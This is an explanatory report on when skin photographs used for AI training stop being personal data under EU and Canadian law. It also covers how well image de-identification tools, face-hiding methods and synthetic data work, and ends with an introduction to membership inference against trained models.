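Supporters of the relative approach think the absolute approach discourages organisations from protecting data. If coded photographs are personal data for every recipient, however little they reveal, a hospital gains less from removing faces and dates. *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, controllers will keep processing personal data under "heavier, messier, and more opaque" arrangements. A companion piece, *Anonymisation After SRB*, rejects the charge that the relative approach lets companies launder data, because processors remain bound by the GDPR if their client can identify people.

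*Anonymisation After SRB* is more critical of how the EDPB applies the approach. It argues that the draft gives hospitals and start-ups no usable procedure, and that its list of possible attackers, from neighbours to foreign intelligence agencies, encourages them to plan for the worst case. It also argues that the EDPB gives too little credit to contracts, audits and monitoring. It favours a presumption that a hospital's data are anonymous for defined recipients if the hospital uses recognised methods, tests them and submits to an independent audit.

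Opponents worry more about what happens to data after they leave the original holder. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in 2016 that data used to single people out should count as personal data even without a name, because advertisers can target people without knowing who they are. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon, a technology policy expert, warns that a weaker definition of personal data would remove legal protection from large amounts of advertising data, which malicious buyers further down the chain of data brokers could then exploit. Berjon also expects large foreign companies to benefit most, since they can afford lawyers to work through the uncertainty.

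The relative approach has been legally stronger since *EDPS v SRB*, and it gives a sensible result for a mole close-up on a locked research system. Its opponents' concern is stronger for photographs that circulate. If a developer decides that its images are anonymous, patients lose their GDPR rights against it, often without knowing that it has the images. Hardly anyone outside the company can check that decision. A better matching tool could also make the decision wrong later, and the EDPB would then treat the images as personal data again. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment as good practice but does not set a schedule.

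### The Digital Omnibus

The dispute over the relative approach has moved to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if another organisation has them or a later recipient could identify the person. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission adopt rules on when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain organisations.

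The Commission's wording went further than *EDPS v SRB* on data passed from one party to another, although the Commission presented it as a clarification of the case law. Suppose a developer that cannot identify anyone publishes coded photographs of tattooed arms. Under that wording, the developer could argue that it was not processing personal data, and that only a downloader who could name a patient had duties under the GDPR. If the downloader was a neighbour acting out of curiosity, the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities might mean that nobody had duties under the regulation.

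The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wanted the law to define what personal data are instead of what they are not, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what is no longer personal data, since this would affect the scope of the law. Some member states asked how anyone would trace pseudonymised datasets and what would happen as identification technology improved, according to a Council of the European Union note.

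The Council, which represents the member states, removed both the new definition and Article 41a from its first compromise text. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described this as burying the Commission's plan. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Part of the idea soon returned in a separate article on pseudonymisation. The Council was expected to agree its position in late June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*.

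The member states finally agreed on 21 October 2026. Their position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The new wording is in Article 25a, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *Daten-Omnibus*:

- Pseudonymised data do not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person.
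- If the third party passes them to someone who can, that is processing of personal data again.
- A firm that processes data on someone else's behalf always remains under the GDPR.

The EDPB would also have to explain how organisations should carry out pseudonymisation and anonymisation in practice.

Article 25a is close to the current case law and the EDPB's draft guidelines, so it would change little for a hospital that already follows them. It differs from the Commission's proposal mainly in its rule on sharing data. A recital in the Council's June draft stated that making data available to someone who can identify the person makes the data personal for both the sender and the recipient. A developer that publishes photographs of tattooed arms would therefore still have duties under the GDPR, because some viewers could identify people by their tattoos.

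The wording does not resolve the hardest question for skin photographs, which is whether a developer can identify a patient from the picture. Even with a better definition of pseudonymisation, the developer would still have to work out whether a particular back or forearm is recognisable.

The Council's position is not yet law. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, sorts them by whether they would strengthen or weaken people's privacy. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start negotiating only once Parliament has a position, so the package will miss the end-of-2026 target that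 EU leaders set in March. Until a final text takes effect, hospitals and developers have to apply the existing definition of personal data as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

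## When does a skin photograph stop being personal information in Canada?

Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law, a skin photograph stops being personal information when there is no "serious possibility" that someone could identify the patient from it, alone or with other available information. The test comes from a court case, because PIPEDA has no procedure for de-identifying data. Many clinics follow provincial law instead, and Ontario and Quebec have their own definitions. Bill C-36, which Parliament has not passed, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and define both de-identified and anonymised information.

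### PIPEDA's short definition

PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Unlike HIPAA's Safe Harbor, it does not list identifiers to remove, and it has no role for an expert who certifies a dataset. Blakes, a Canadian law firm, notes that PIPEDA does not define "anonymized" or "de-identified" information, or specify whether such data count as personal information. A clinic deciding whether its images are outside the Act can rely only on the definition of personal information and how courts and the regulator have interpreted it.

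Courts interpret the definition of personal information broadly. According to the *Interpretation Bulletin* from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, even unrecorded information can count, such as live video or a biological sample. A clinical photograph is clearly about the patient, so the difficult question in Canada, as in Europe, is whether the patient is identifiable.

The bulletin also summarises findings relevant to coded photographs. The Commissioner found that IP addresses were personal information for an internet provider that could link them to its customers. Employees in vehicles with GPS trackers were identifiable even though not every user of the system could always tell who was driving. Background notes about a patient were still personal information when a doctor kept them apart from the medical assessment. A clinic therefore cannot take a photograph outside PIPEDA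 just by storing the key that links it to the patient elsewhere. These findings do not settle whether the same coded file can be personal information for the clinic but not for a developer, a question the EU's highest court answered in *EDPS v SRB*.

### *Gordon v. Canada*

The "serious possibility" test comes from a 2008 Federal Court case about Health Canada's database of suspected adverse reactions to health products. A reporter from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, had asked for the records. The database had about 125 fields and covered about 180,000 reactions between 1965 and 2006, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Gordon v. Canada (Health), 2008 FC 258* (2014).

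Health Canada released most of the fields but withheld "province", which recorded where the report came from, not always where the patient lived. Health Canada argued that someone could use this field to identify patients. The Information Commissioner agreed, so the reporter went to court.

The court sided with Health Canada. It considered a field personal information if someone could use it to identify the patient, either alone or with other sources, including public ones. Health Canada had filed three affidavits explaining how the province could help identify patients, especially in smaller provinces and territories. The court accepted them as substantial evidence that releasing the field would significantly increase the possibility of identification. The CBC also argued that the public interest outweighed the patients' privacy, but the court refused to interfere with the minister's good-faith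 decision.

The earlier example of a woman in her forties with a rare skin condition shows how much a patient's province can reveal. At the same rates, Ontario, with about 16 million people, would have about 160 such patients, while Prince Edward Island, with about 180,000, would have about two.

*Gordon* arose under the Privacy Act, which covers federal government institutions, not companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner applies the same test under PIPEDA, which also refers to an "identifiable" individual. In *Gordon*, Health Canada was deciding whether to give data to a journalist, who could publish them, so the court considered what people could work out from public sources. A clinic that licenses photographs to one developer, by contrast, can restrict who sees them, and *Gordon* gives little guidance on how much a contract or a locked system reduces the possibility of identification.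 The court also did not express "serious possibility" as a percentage.

### The coded forearm photograph

Suppose a private dermatologist in Winnipeg, who has to follow PIPEDA, sends a developer a photograph of a forearm with one mole. The dermatologist has replaced the patient's name with a code and kept the key. The record lists a 47-year-old woman from Manitoba with a benign mole.

For the dermatologist, the photograph is still personal information, because the key links it to a name. Whether it is personal information for the developer is less certain. Manitoba has about 1.5 million residents, roughly 10,000 of them women of that age. One mole on a forearm narrows the list, but not to one person. If the developer has no named pictures to compare with the photograph and no way to get the key, there is probably no serious possibility that it could identify her.

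As under the GDPR, the answer changes if the contract lets the developer ask for her name, if the developer has its own named pictures to compare with hers, or if the forearm has a custom tattoo. If the developer puts the collection online, the case is much closer to *Gordon*, and the developer would have to consider everyone who might recognise the arm or have another picture of it.

### Ontario's health privacy law

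PIPEDA often does not apply to the clinic that took the photograph. Provinces have authority over hospitals, and the federal government has exempted custodians in four provinces that have their own health privacy laws. In Ontario, that law is the Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA).

Unlike PIPEDA, Ontario's PHIPA defines "de-identify". A custodian must remove any information that identifies the patient. The custodian must also remove any information that someone could use, alone or with other information, to identify the patient, if that use is "reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances". Information that meets this standard is no longer personal health information, so a photograph de-identified under PHIPA is close to what European law calls anonymous.

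A Toronto clinic therefore has a legal test but no official method for applying it to a photograph, because the Ontario guidelines on measuring risk cover only structured data. The clinic could use the guidelines for the patient's age, region and diagnosis, but would need another way to assess the photograph.

Writing as Ontario's information and privacy commissioner in *Ripe for public debate*, Kosseim explains that PHIPA has also barred re-identification since 2019, with certain exceptions. Wilfully breaking this rule is an offence. HIPAA has no similar ban for a company that buys de-identified images and uses them for its own purposes.

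### Decision 175

The same commissioner's office investigated a health information custodian's sale of de-identified patient data to a corporation after learning of it from a *Toronto Star* article. It published its findings as PHIPA Decision 175.

PHIPA applied even though the buyer received only de-identified data, because the data were still identifiable when the custodian started work on them. PHIPA defines "use" as viewing, handling or otherwise dealing with personal health information, so the office concluded that de-identifying records is itself a use. European law similarly treats anonymising personal data as a form of processing.

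A custodian in Ontario does not need patients' consent for this use, but must meet certain conditions, including giving written public notice. The notice must state clearly that the custodian de-identifies patient information and sells the result, and must explain the purposes of the sale. A skin clinic that plans to sell photographs for AI training should describe those plans in its notice. Saying only that it uses records "to improve care" would probably not be enough.

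The custodian must also take reasonable steps to protect the records while it de-identifies them. Its contract with the buyer needs extra privacy and security controls to keep the data de-identified. Kosseim also recommends regularly assessing the risk of re-identification, which makes sense for photographs because matching software keeps improving.

The decision requires more openness than the Australian regulator did in the I-MED inquiry, where it took no action against a company that had not told patients about sharing their scans. An Ontario clinic that did the same would probably break PHIPA, even if nobody could identify a patient from the images. But a notice gives patients much less control than consent does. Many patients will never read it, and those who do and object to the sale may have to find another dermatologist.

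Kosseim also warns that inferences from de-identified health data can affect everyone who shares a characteristic, for example through discrimination or the denial of insurance. Better de-identification cannot solve this problem. If an insurer learned from a set of skin images that people with a certain condition often develop a costly disease, it could charge everyone with that condition more without identifying anyone in the dataset.

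### Quebec's anonymisation regulation

Quebec has the most detailed anonymisation rules of the three. Its private-sector privacy law distinguishes de-identified information from anonymised information. De-identified information no longer identifies a person directly, but the law still covers it. Information is anonymised if it is reasonably foreseeable, at all times, that it irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly.

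A regulation in force since May 2024 sets out how to reach that standard. For a Montreal developer with a collection of skin photographs, the main steps would be:

1. Decide what the anonymised photographs are for, and put a qualified person in charge of the process.
2. Remove names and other details that identify patients directly.
3. Analyse the remaining risk, including the risk from other information that is reasonably available, especially in public.
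4. Choose anonymisation techniques and security measures that suit those risks.
5. Analyse the risk again, and repeat the assessment periodically as technology changes.

The analysis covers whether someone could isolate a person in the data, connect separate records about the same person, or infer personal information from the data. These are essentially the EU's three criteria of singling out, linkability and inference. The remaining risk must be "very low", but the developer does not have to show that it is zero. Like HIPAA's "very small", this standard has no numerical threshold.

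The regulation suits photographs better than a fixed list of identifiers would, because it requires someone to consider what a picture could be compared with. The periodic assessment is especially useful because the developer has to check whether its old images are still anonymous if face search or mole matching improves. But if the developer has already published the images, it may learn that they are identifiable too late to do much about it.

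### What Bill C-36 would change

Bill C-36 is the federal government's third attempt to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. Gowling WLG (2026) reports that Bill C-11 died when Parliament was dissolved in 2021, and Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. As introduced on 15 June, *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act.

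The bill defines de-identified and anonymized information separately. To "de-identify" personal information is to change it so that it does not directly identify anyone, "although a risk of the individual being identified remains". The result would still be personal information. To "anonymize" it is to change it irreversibly and permanently so that there is "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" that anyone could be identified from it, directly or indirectly, by any means. The new Act would not apply to anonymized information.

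A company could therefore not avoid the Act by replacing names with codes. The table compares the bill with the laws now in force.

| Law | Status | Meaning of "de-identified" | When information falls outside the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | In force | Not defined | When there is no serious possibility of identification |
| Ontario's PHIPA | In force | No information left that could foreseeably identify the patient | Once de-identified, though the ban on re-identification still applies |
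| Quebec's private-sector law | In force | No longer identifies the person directly | Once anonymised, with a very low remaining risk |
| Bill C-36 | Proposed | Does not identify the person directly, but a risk remains | Once anonymised, with no reasonably foreseeable risk |

If the bill passes, a Toronto clinic's de-identified photographs would no longer be personal health information under PHIPA, but a company that bought them would still have to protect them as personal information under the federal Act. The company would have to check whether the photographs also met the federal definition of anonymised.

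The failed Bill C-27 defined "anonymize" more strictly than Bill C-36 does. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, it required an organisation to ensure that "no individual can be identified" by any means, and to follow generally accepted best practices. Hardly any clinical photograph could have met that standard while the clinic still had the original, because someone with access to the archive could match the two. Bill C-36 adds "reasonably foreseeable" and "in the circumstances", so a close-up of an ordinary mole on a secure system could qualify. Torys (2026) notes that the new wording is in line with Quebec's law and Ontario's rules for the public sector.

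Bill C-36 could still be stricter than *Gordon*. A court might not see a 1.3% risk, the rough estimate given earlier for a plain forearm photograph, as a "serious possibility", but the risk is foreseeable. The regulator or a court could, however, decide that "reasonably" excludes such small risks. The bill would let the government make regulations on anonymisation, which could clarify this point and whether a copy can be anonymous while the clinic keeps the original and the key.

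Under the bill, an organisation could de-identify or anonymise photographs without the patient's knowledge or consent. When de-identifying them, it would have to consider the risk of identification and choose measures that fit its purpose and the sensitivity of the information. The bill lists health information as an example of sensitive information, so a skin clinic would need stronger measures than a shop with a list of purchases. Anonymising would also count as "disposing" of information, so if a patient asked a company to dispose of her photograph, it might keep an anonymised copy.

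Lawyers disagree about what this means for AI developers. Torys suggests that developers may be reassured that the government recognises the usefulness of de-identified data, since anonymisation can make models less effective. Baker McKenzie (2026) warns that the restrictions could limit the use of de-identified information for AI training. Both are right about part of the bill, which would let a developer keep detailed images for some internal work without consent, but not publish or sell them as unregulated data.

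### The proposed ban on re-identification

Bill C-36 would prohibit an organisation from using de-identified information to identify someone, with some exceptions. A company could identify people to test its security, its de-identification methods, or the fairness and accuracy of a model that it developed with de-identified information. For example, it might need to link some images back to patient records to check whether a model misses more cancers on dark skin. It could also identify a patient who had given valid consent.

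If a developer's model flagged a supposedly benign mole as a likely melanoma, the developer could not ask for the patient's consent without first finding out who she was. The bill has an exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life or health, but a slow-growing cancer might not qualify. The developer could also ask the new regulator to authorise the identification as "clearly in the interests of the individual". It would be better to get this authorisation before training begins, so that a patient with melanoma does not have to wait for it.

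An organisation that knowingly broke the re-identification ban would commit an offence. The maximum fine would be the greater of C$25 million or 5% of its gross global revenue, or the greater of C$20 million or 4% under a simpler criminal procedure. For many other violations, the regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue without a prosecution. Those penalties would not cover breaches of the re-identification ban or of the duty to de-identify data properly.

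This looks like a weakness, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the company acted knowingly. The regulator might get around it by penalising the company for a related violation, such as using personal information without consent or failing to protect it. It could also order the company to stop, and knowingly disobeying that order would be an offence.

The ban would cover fewer people than Ontario's. The proposed Act generally applies to commercial activities and exempts individuals who use information only for personal or domestic purposes, so the ban would not apply to a curious neighbour who recognised a patient in a public dataset. The ban would also cover only de-identified information. If a company identified someone in a supposedly anonymised photograph, the regulator would probably have to argue that the photograph had never been properly anonymised or had become personal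 information again.

### A new privacy regulator

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner now oversees PIPEDA, but it cannot impose fines under the Act. Bill C-36 would move this work to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would also oversee online safety. The cabinet would designate one of the Commission's members as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. According to DLA Piper (2026), the new body could issue binding orders, impose penalties and conduct audits, powers that Bill C-27 would have divided among three bodies. The existing Commissioner would still oversee how the federal government handles personal information, as The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reports.

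OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign by a Canadian digital rights group, welcomes the bill's stronger consent and deletion rights but opposes the change of regulator because the cabinet would appoint the new commission, which would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister. Solomon is also trying to attract foreign AI investors to Canada. The bill would require the commission to consider economic growth, competition and innovation in its decisions, along with the sensitivity of the information and the interests of children.

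This criticism is particularly relevant to medical images, because the commission might have to decide whether an AI company that the minister wanted to attract had really anonymised its training set. The bill includes some protection against biased decisions, since the commissioner who investigates a complaint could not hear the company's challenge to the result, and either side could appeal to the Federal Court. Canada needs a privacy regulator that can fine companies, but Parliament could give that power to the existing Privacy Commissioner.

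### Where the bill stands

Bill C-36 had reached second reading in the House of Commons by late July 2026, but the Parliament of Canada had not recorded any second-reading debate. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reported in September that the fall session would decide the bill's fate. The bill still needed committee study and the remaining House votes, then Senate approval.

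Bill C-36's new privacy rules also could not take effect until another bill, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, creates the commission that Bill C-36 would turn into a privacy regulator. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Geist that the new rules will not apply until about 2030. A developer that collects skin photographs now has to follow PIPEDA or the relevant provincial law, but should record how it de-identified each image because it may still be using the collection when the federal test changes.

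## What do image de-identification tools remove, and what do they destroy?

Software can reliably clear the standard data fields in an image file. It is worse at finding names in free text, and there is little evidence on how well it handles colour photographs. Faces are the hardest to de-identify, because most methods that hide a face also change the skin colour or texture that a dermatologist needs to see.

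### Hidden data in the file

Suppose the Boston clinic is preparing a folder of photographs for a developer and starts by removing the data that the cameras recorded. Most of the photographs are JPEG files, which store this data in a segment called EXIF, alongside the compressed picture and other segments. Free tools such as ExifTool can delete the EXIF segment without decompressing the picture, so the image loses no quality. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* advises deleting any other segment that isn't known to be safe.

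Software uses an image's colour profile to determine how to display the colours. Deleting the profile can change how red a rash looks on screen, so the clinic should check it and keep it.

Clearing the EXIF data does not remove a patient's name from the file or folder name. Some files also contain a small preview, which can still show the whole face after someone crops the main picture. If a hospital wraps a JPEG in DICOM, the standard hospital format, a tool may clean the DICOM fields but leave the camera's metadata in the JPEG. The clinic can find these failures by opening the finished files in a metadata viewer and searching for names, record numbers and dates from the originals.

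Software can blank or replace the fixed DICOM fields that hold details such as the patient's name and birth date. It can also shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the time between visits. Free-text fields and the private fields that manufacturers add are harder to clean.

### The MIDI benchmark

The best recent test of these tools is the MIDI-B challenge, which the US National Cancer Institute and its partners ran in 2024. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers planted invented names, dates and numbers in radiology files that were already de-identified. Ten teams then cleaned 29,660 files from 322 patients, and scoring software checked whether the identifiers were gone and the useful data remained. The teams scored between 97.91% and 99.93%.

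These scores make the tools look safer than they are, because only 5,816 of the 581,265 actions the software checked (1%) involved removing identifying text from the data fields. A tool could have left all of that text in place and still scored about 99%. The teams failed between 103 and 1,338 of the text-removal actions (1.8% to 23%). In one case, software deleted the word "mass" from the description of a breast scan but kept the number after it, which had the format of a US Social Security number.

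The test included only 15 checks of burned-in text, meaning text that is part of the image itself. Four teams passed all 15, but the team with the highest overall score failed 11. When Pei and colleagues gave each type of action equal weight, that team's score fell to 92.39%, which ranked eighth out of ten. Even a perfect result on 15 checks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection* describes a larger test set for this problem, with 550 images made from the MIDI-B data.

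Tools can also remove too much. One team's software altered the picture in 864 of 29,471 checks where it should have made no change. In another example, software covered the harmless label "SEMI-UPRIGHT" on a scan. A similar mistake on a skin photograph could hide part of the lesion.

MIDI-B contained no colour photographs; most of its files were CT, MRI and PET scans. Its results for data fields should apply reasonably well to skin photographs stored as DICOM files, because the fields are largely the same. But the results don't show how well a tool removes EXIF data from a phone picture or whether it would detect a tattoo.

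The results for text burned into scans are also a poor guide to dermatology photographs. Text on a scan is usually printed in straight lines, while a dermatology photograph may show a handwritten sticker or a ruler with the patient's number on it, tilted or curved around an arm. The MIDI Task Group warns that software may struggle to detect such labels. A clinic can avoid the problem in future by photographing the label separately.

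### Cropping and masking

Cropping to the lesion removes the background, jewellery, most tattoos and the neighbouring moles. Dermoscopic images need little cropping because they are already close-ups. Some programs only hide the cropped-out area and keep it in the file, so the clinic should export a new file and check that the rest of the picture is gone.

A tightly cropped picture can still identify someone if it shows an eye. In *ROFI*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared pictures of eye patients with their identity-card photographs. Face-recognition software correctly identified 32% of patients from the left eye alone and 26% from the right. A close-up of a cancer on the eyelid may therefore need as much protection as a wider picture of the face.

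Cropping removes information about size, body site and the pattern of a rash. If the developer needs the whole forearm, the clinic can cover a tattoo or the background with a solid block. This removes the covered detail completely if the block overwrites the original pixels, but a person or a detection tool has to find the tattoo first. A second reviewer can check for missed tattoos, and an image search on the finished picture may show whether it still leads to the patient. Masking doesn't work if the patient came in with a reaction to the tattoo ink, because the block would hide the reaction.

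Masks can also make a model less accurate. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) warns that a model trained on redacted images can adapt to distortions that are absent in clinical use, and then perform worse on unredacted images. If a cancer clinic masks its photographs and a general clinic doesn't, a model could learn to associate black boxes with cancer, just as it can learn to associate rulers with cancer.

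The paper proposes filling the redacted area with generated content. On skin, the software would have to invent what was under the mask, and it might replace a mole with healthy skin. *Face Beneath the Ink* (2022) describes software that removes facial tattoos from photographs. It worked well in many cases but struggled when tattoos covered most of the face. It was designed to improve face recognition, so the researchers had no particular reason to preserve a rash under the ink.

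### Hiding a face

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and pixelation replaces each small block of pixels with its average colour. Both can leave a large red area visible but destroy fine details such as scaling or small pimples. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) lists manual cropping or blurring as the method for de-identifying photographs. Software can detect and blur faces, but it may miss a face that is partly outside the frame.

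An older method called k-Same replaces a face with the average of k faces, which limits the chance of identification to about 1/k. Averaging also dilutes any sign of disease, and a larger k dilutes it more. If one of 11 people has rosacea and the others have normal skin, the averaged face shows only about 9% of the extra redness.

Face swapping puts another person's features on the patient's head, usually keeping the pose and expression. Synthetic replacement is similar, but uses a face generated by software. Many of these methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another classifies them as real or generated.

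Park (2022), in *Current Landscape of Generative Adversarial Networks for Facial Deidentification in Dermatology*, reviewed 18 studies, published up to May 2021, of GAN-based methods for de-identifying faces. The review rated each method using the example images in its study. Only three methods preserved skin colour, five partly preserved it, six did not, and four could not be rated. None fully preserved texture, and only two partly preserved it. Most of the methods were designed to keep features such as expression, which are more important for video calls than for diagnosis.

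The review also tested two of the best publicly available methods on photographs of skin disease. The first combines one person's identity with the attributes of another picture. Taking the attributes from the patient's picture preserved the pose and expression but lost the redness and pigment. Taking the identity from it preserved some of the skin condition, without fine detail, but would defeat the purpose of hiding the patient. The second method preserved redness and pigment on the forehead, which it did not replace, but lost much of both on the middle and lower face.

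### What has improved since 2022

Newer methods produce more realistic faces, and a few try to preserve signs of disease. *Face Anonymization Made Simple* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The paper mentions medical images as a use, but the method keeps expression, pose and gaze, which are not the features that matter most in a skin photograph. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes methods that hide identity in the camera sensor, before the camera saves a normal picture. A clinic could rarely use these because the doctor needs the original.

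Tian and colleagues made more progress on medical photographs. Their software, ROFI, changes the patient's face but puts back the features it has learned to associate with eye disease. They compared it with other methods on patients from a Shanghai hospital. The table shows how often face-recognition software failed to identify the patient. It also shows how well doctors' findings on the conjunctiva, the membrane over the white of the eye, agreed between the altered and original pictures. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

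| Method | Patient not identified | Agreement with original |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 90.9% | 0.33 |
| AI-regenerated face | 93.1% | 0.24 |
| Face swap | 74.9% | 0.52 |
| Digital Mask, an earlier method for eye patients | 94.8% | 0.10 |
| G2Face, a general face de-identification method | 93.5% | 0.45 |
| ROFI | 96.5% | 0.92 |

ROFI also did well on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, around the eye. Doctors' diagnoses from the processed and original pictures agreed almost perfectly, with an agreement score of 0.96. The tumour outlines matched less well, with an overlap score of 0.74 out of 1, so the processed pictures would be less suitable for measuring a tumour.

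This is strong evidence that software can hide a face and keep some signs of disease, at least around the eyes. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Facial Privacy Protection for Ocular Diagnosis* describes another method designed to help diagnose eye disease. Neither study shows that a rash on the cheeks would remain visible. Tian and colleagues tested ROFI only on Asian patients, so it is unclear how well it would preserve redness or pigment on other skin tones.

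ROFI is also reversible. Anyone with the restoring software and the right key can recover a close copy of the original face. This is useful when a hospital needs to compare a patient's pictures over several years, but it means the pictures are at best pseudonymised for the hospital under the GDPR.

### A rash across the face

Suppose a patient has a red rash across both cheeks and the bridge of her nose. It spares the folds between her nose and mouth, which makes her doctor suspect lupus.

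The traditional way to hide a patient's identity in a photograph is a black bar over the eyes. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How much of a face is a face*, tested this on computer-generated faces. They covered different features, used an image generator to fill the gaps, and compared the rebuilt faces with the originals using face-matching software. The software matched 98.87% of the 8,702 faces analysed when only the eyes had been covered. Covering the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth reduced this to 33.93%. Covering nearly twice as much of the face gave similar results.

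These figures probably overstate the risk from a stranger, who would have to match the rebuilt face to a different photograph, taken in different light and from another angle. The software also compared pairs of pictures instead of searching a large gallery. But even without software, the patient's friends could probably recognise her despite the bar.

Covering all four features would protect her better and leave her cheeks visible. Cho and colleagues suggest this could suit dermatology, and it might work for acne on the cheeks. But for this patient, it would hide the rash on her nose and probably part of the folds that make the doctor suspect lupus.

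A small square of one cheek would hide her identity even better, but it would show only red skin and not the distribution of the rash, one of the main clues to the diagnosis. Face swapping would keep a whole face in the picture, but it might fade the redness or spread it across the folds. The picture could look convincing and still teach the model the wrong pattern.

The clinic could instead share close-ups of both cheeks with a written description, such as "cheeks and nose, folds spared". A model could use the description as an extra input, but it would not learn to recognise the distribution from images. A developer that needs the model to do so probably needs the original photograph, with the patient's consent or strict controls on access.

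### Codes and human checks

Next, the clinic replaces each record number with a random code. If it computed the code from the number with a public formula, anyone with a laptop could run all million six-digit numbers through the formula in seconds and see which one produces Ellen Marsh's code. The clinic also has to replace the number everywhere else it appears, including file names and the spreadsheet accompanying the images.

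Software can check whether patient numbers were replaced correctly by comparing the finished files with the clinic's list of old and new codes. In MIDI-B, seven of the ten teams made no errors, and the other three made between 14 and 93 errors in 429 checks. If one patient ends up with two codes, her pictures may appear in both the training set and the test set.

Finally, a person checks the results. If a reviewer looks at 300 photographs from a collection of 10,000 and finds no identifiers, as many as 1% of the collection, or 100 photographs, could still contain them. The MIDI Task Group considers it most cautious to have at least one person check every image, although people get tired and miss things. For data fields, it suggests sorting the text and removing duplicates, so that a reviewer can scan a short list where a stray name stands out.

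A skin clinic could reasonably check every photograph of a face, limb or whole body but only a sample of its dermoscopic close-ups. It could also borrow MIDI-B's method and add test photographs containing invented names or fake tattoos. If the reviewers miss five of 50 test photographs, they are probably missing some real identifiers too.

### Training on synthetic skin

A developer could avoid editing patients' photographs by training on computer-generated ones, but several studies of this approach have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), only one of eight mixtures of real and synthetic images beat real images alone. In another experiment, generated pictures of skin disease were often medically inaccurate and made diagnosis worse. Correcting them with expert feedback raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points.

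Adding synthetic images to real ones can help with rare conditions. In *LesionGen* (2025), this raised overall accuracy from 65.0% to 65.3% on one test set and from 73.7% to 75.6% on another. On the first test set, the model trained only on real images was never right when it diagnosed one of the rarer conditions, but with synthetic images added it was right half the time. Developers still need patients' photographs for this kind of training.

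In *S-SYNTH* (2024), models performed about as well when synthetic images replaced some of the real ones, but worse when synthetic images replaced all of them. The quality of the generator also matters. *DermaFlux* (2026) compared models trained on 6,000 synthetic lesions from each of two generators, and the models trained on images from its own generator did consistently better.

In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), a model trained only on one type of synthetic image reached an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on real photographs. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 82.5% on medium skin tones but fell from 89.7% to 85.2% on dark skin, a loss that the average doesn't show. Another type of synthetic image did slightly worse overall than real photographs.

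Training on synthetic images can therefore match training on real photographs in some tests, but it isn't yet a dependable replacement. Many generators learn from real photographs and can memorise some of them, so the developer still needs permission to use those photographs. The developer also needs real photographs to test whether the finished model works on patients.

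## Can a trained model reveal whose images it learned from?

A trained model can sometimes reveal whether a patient's photograph was in its training set, but usually only to someone who already has the photograph. Image generators can reveal more, because some produce near-copies of their training images. Developers can limit both risks by adding noise during training, but this makes the model less accurate, especially on rare diseases. In Europe, a model that leaks patients' data can itself count as personal data, while HIPAA's rules do not mention models.

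### How membership inference works

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a trained model whether a given person's data were in its training set. Suppose someone has the photograph of Ellen Marsh's forearm and wants to know whether a company trained its skin model on it. They upload the photograph, and the model returns "benign mole" with 97% confidence. Models tend to give slightly higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on, so the score might be a clue that the photograph was in the training set, or it might just mean that the mole is easy to recognise.

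To find out, the attacker trains comparison models on similar photographs, some with Ellen's picture and some without. If models trained without it are usually about 90% confident, models trained with it are usually about 97% confident, and the company's model is close to 97%, the company probably trained on her picture. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits this method to Shokri and colleagues, who called the comparison models "shadow models" in 2017.

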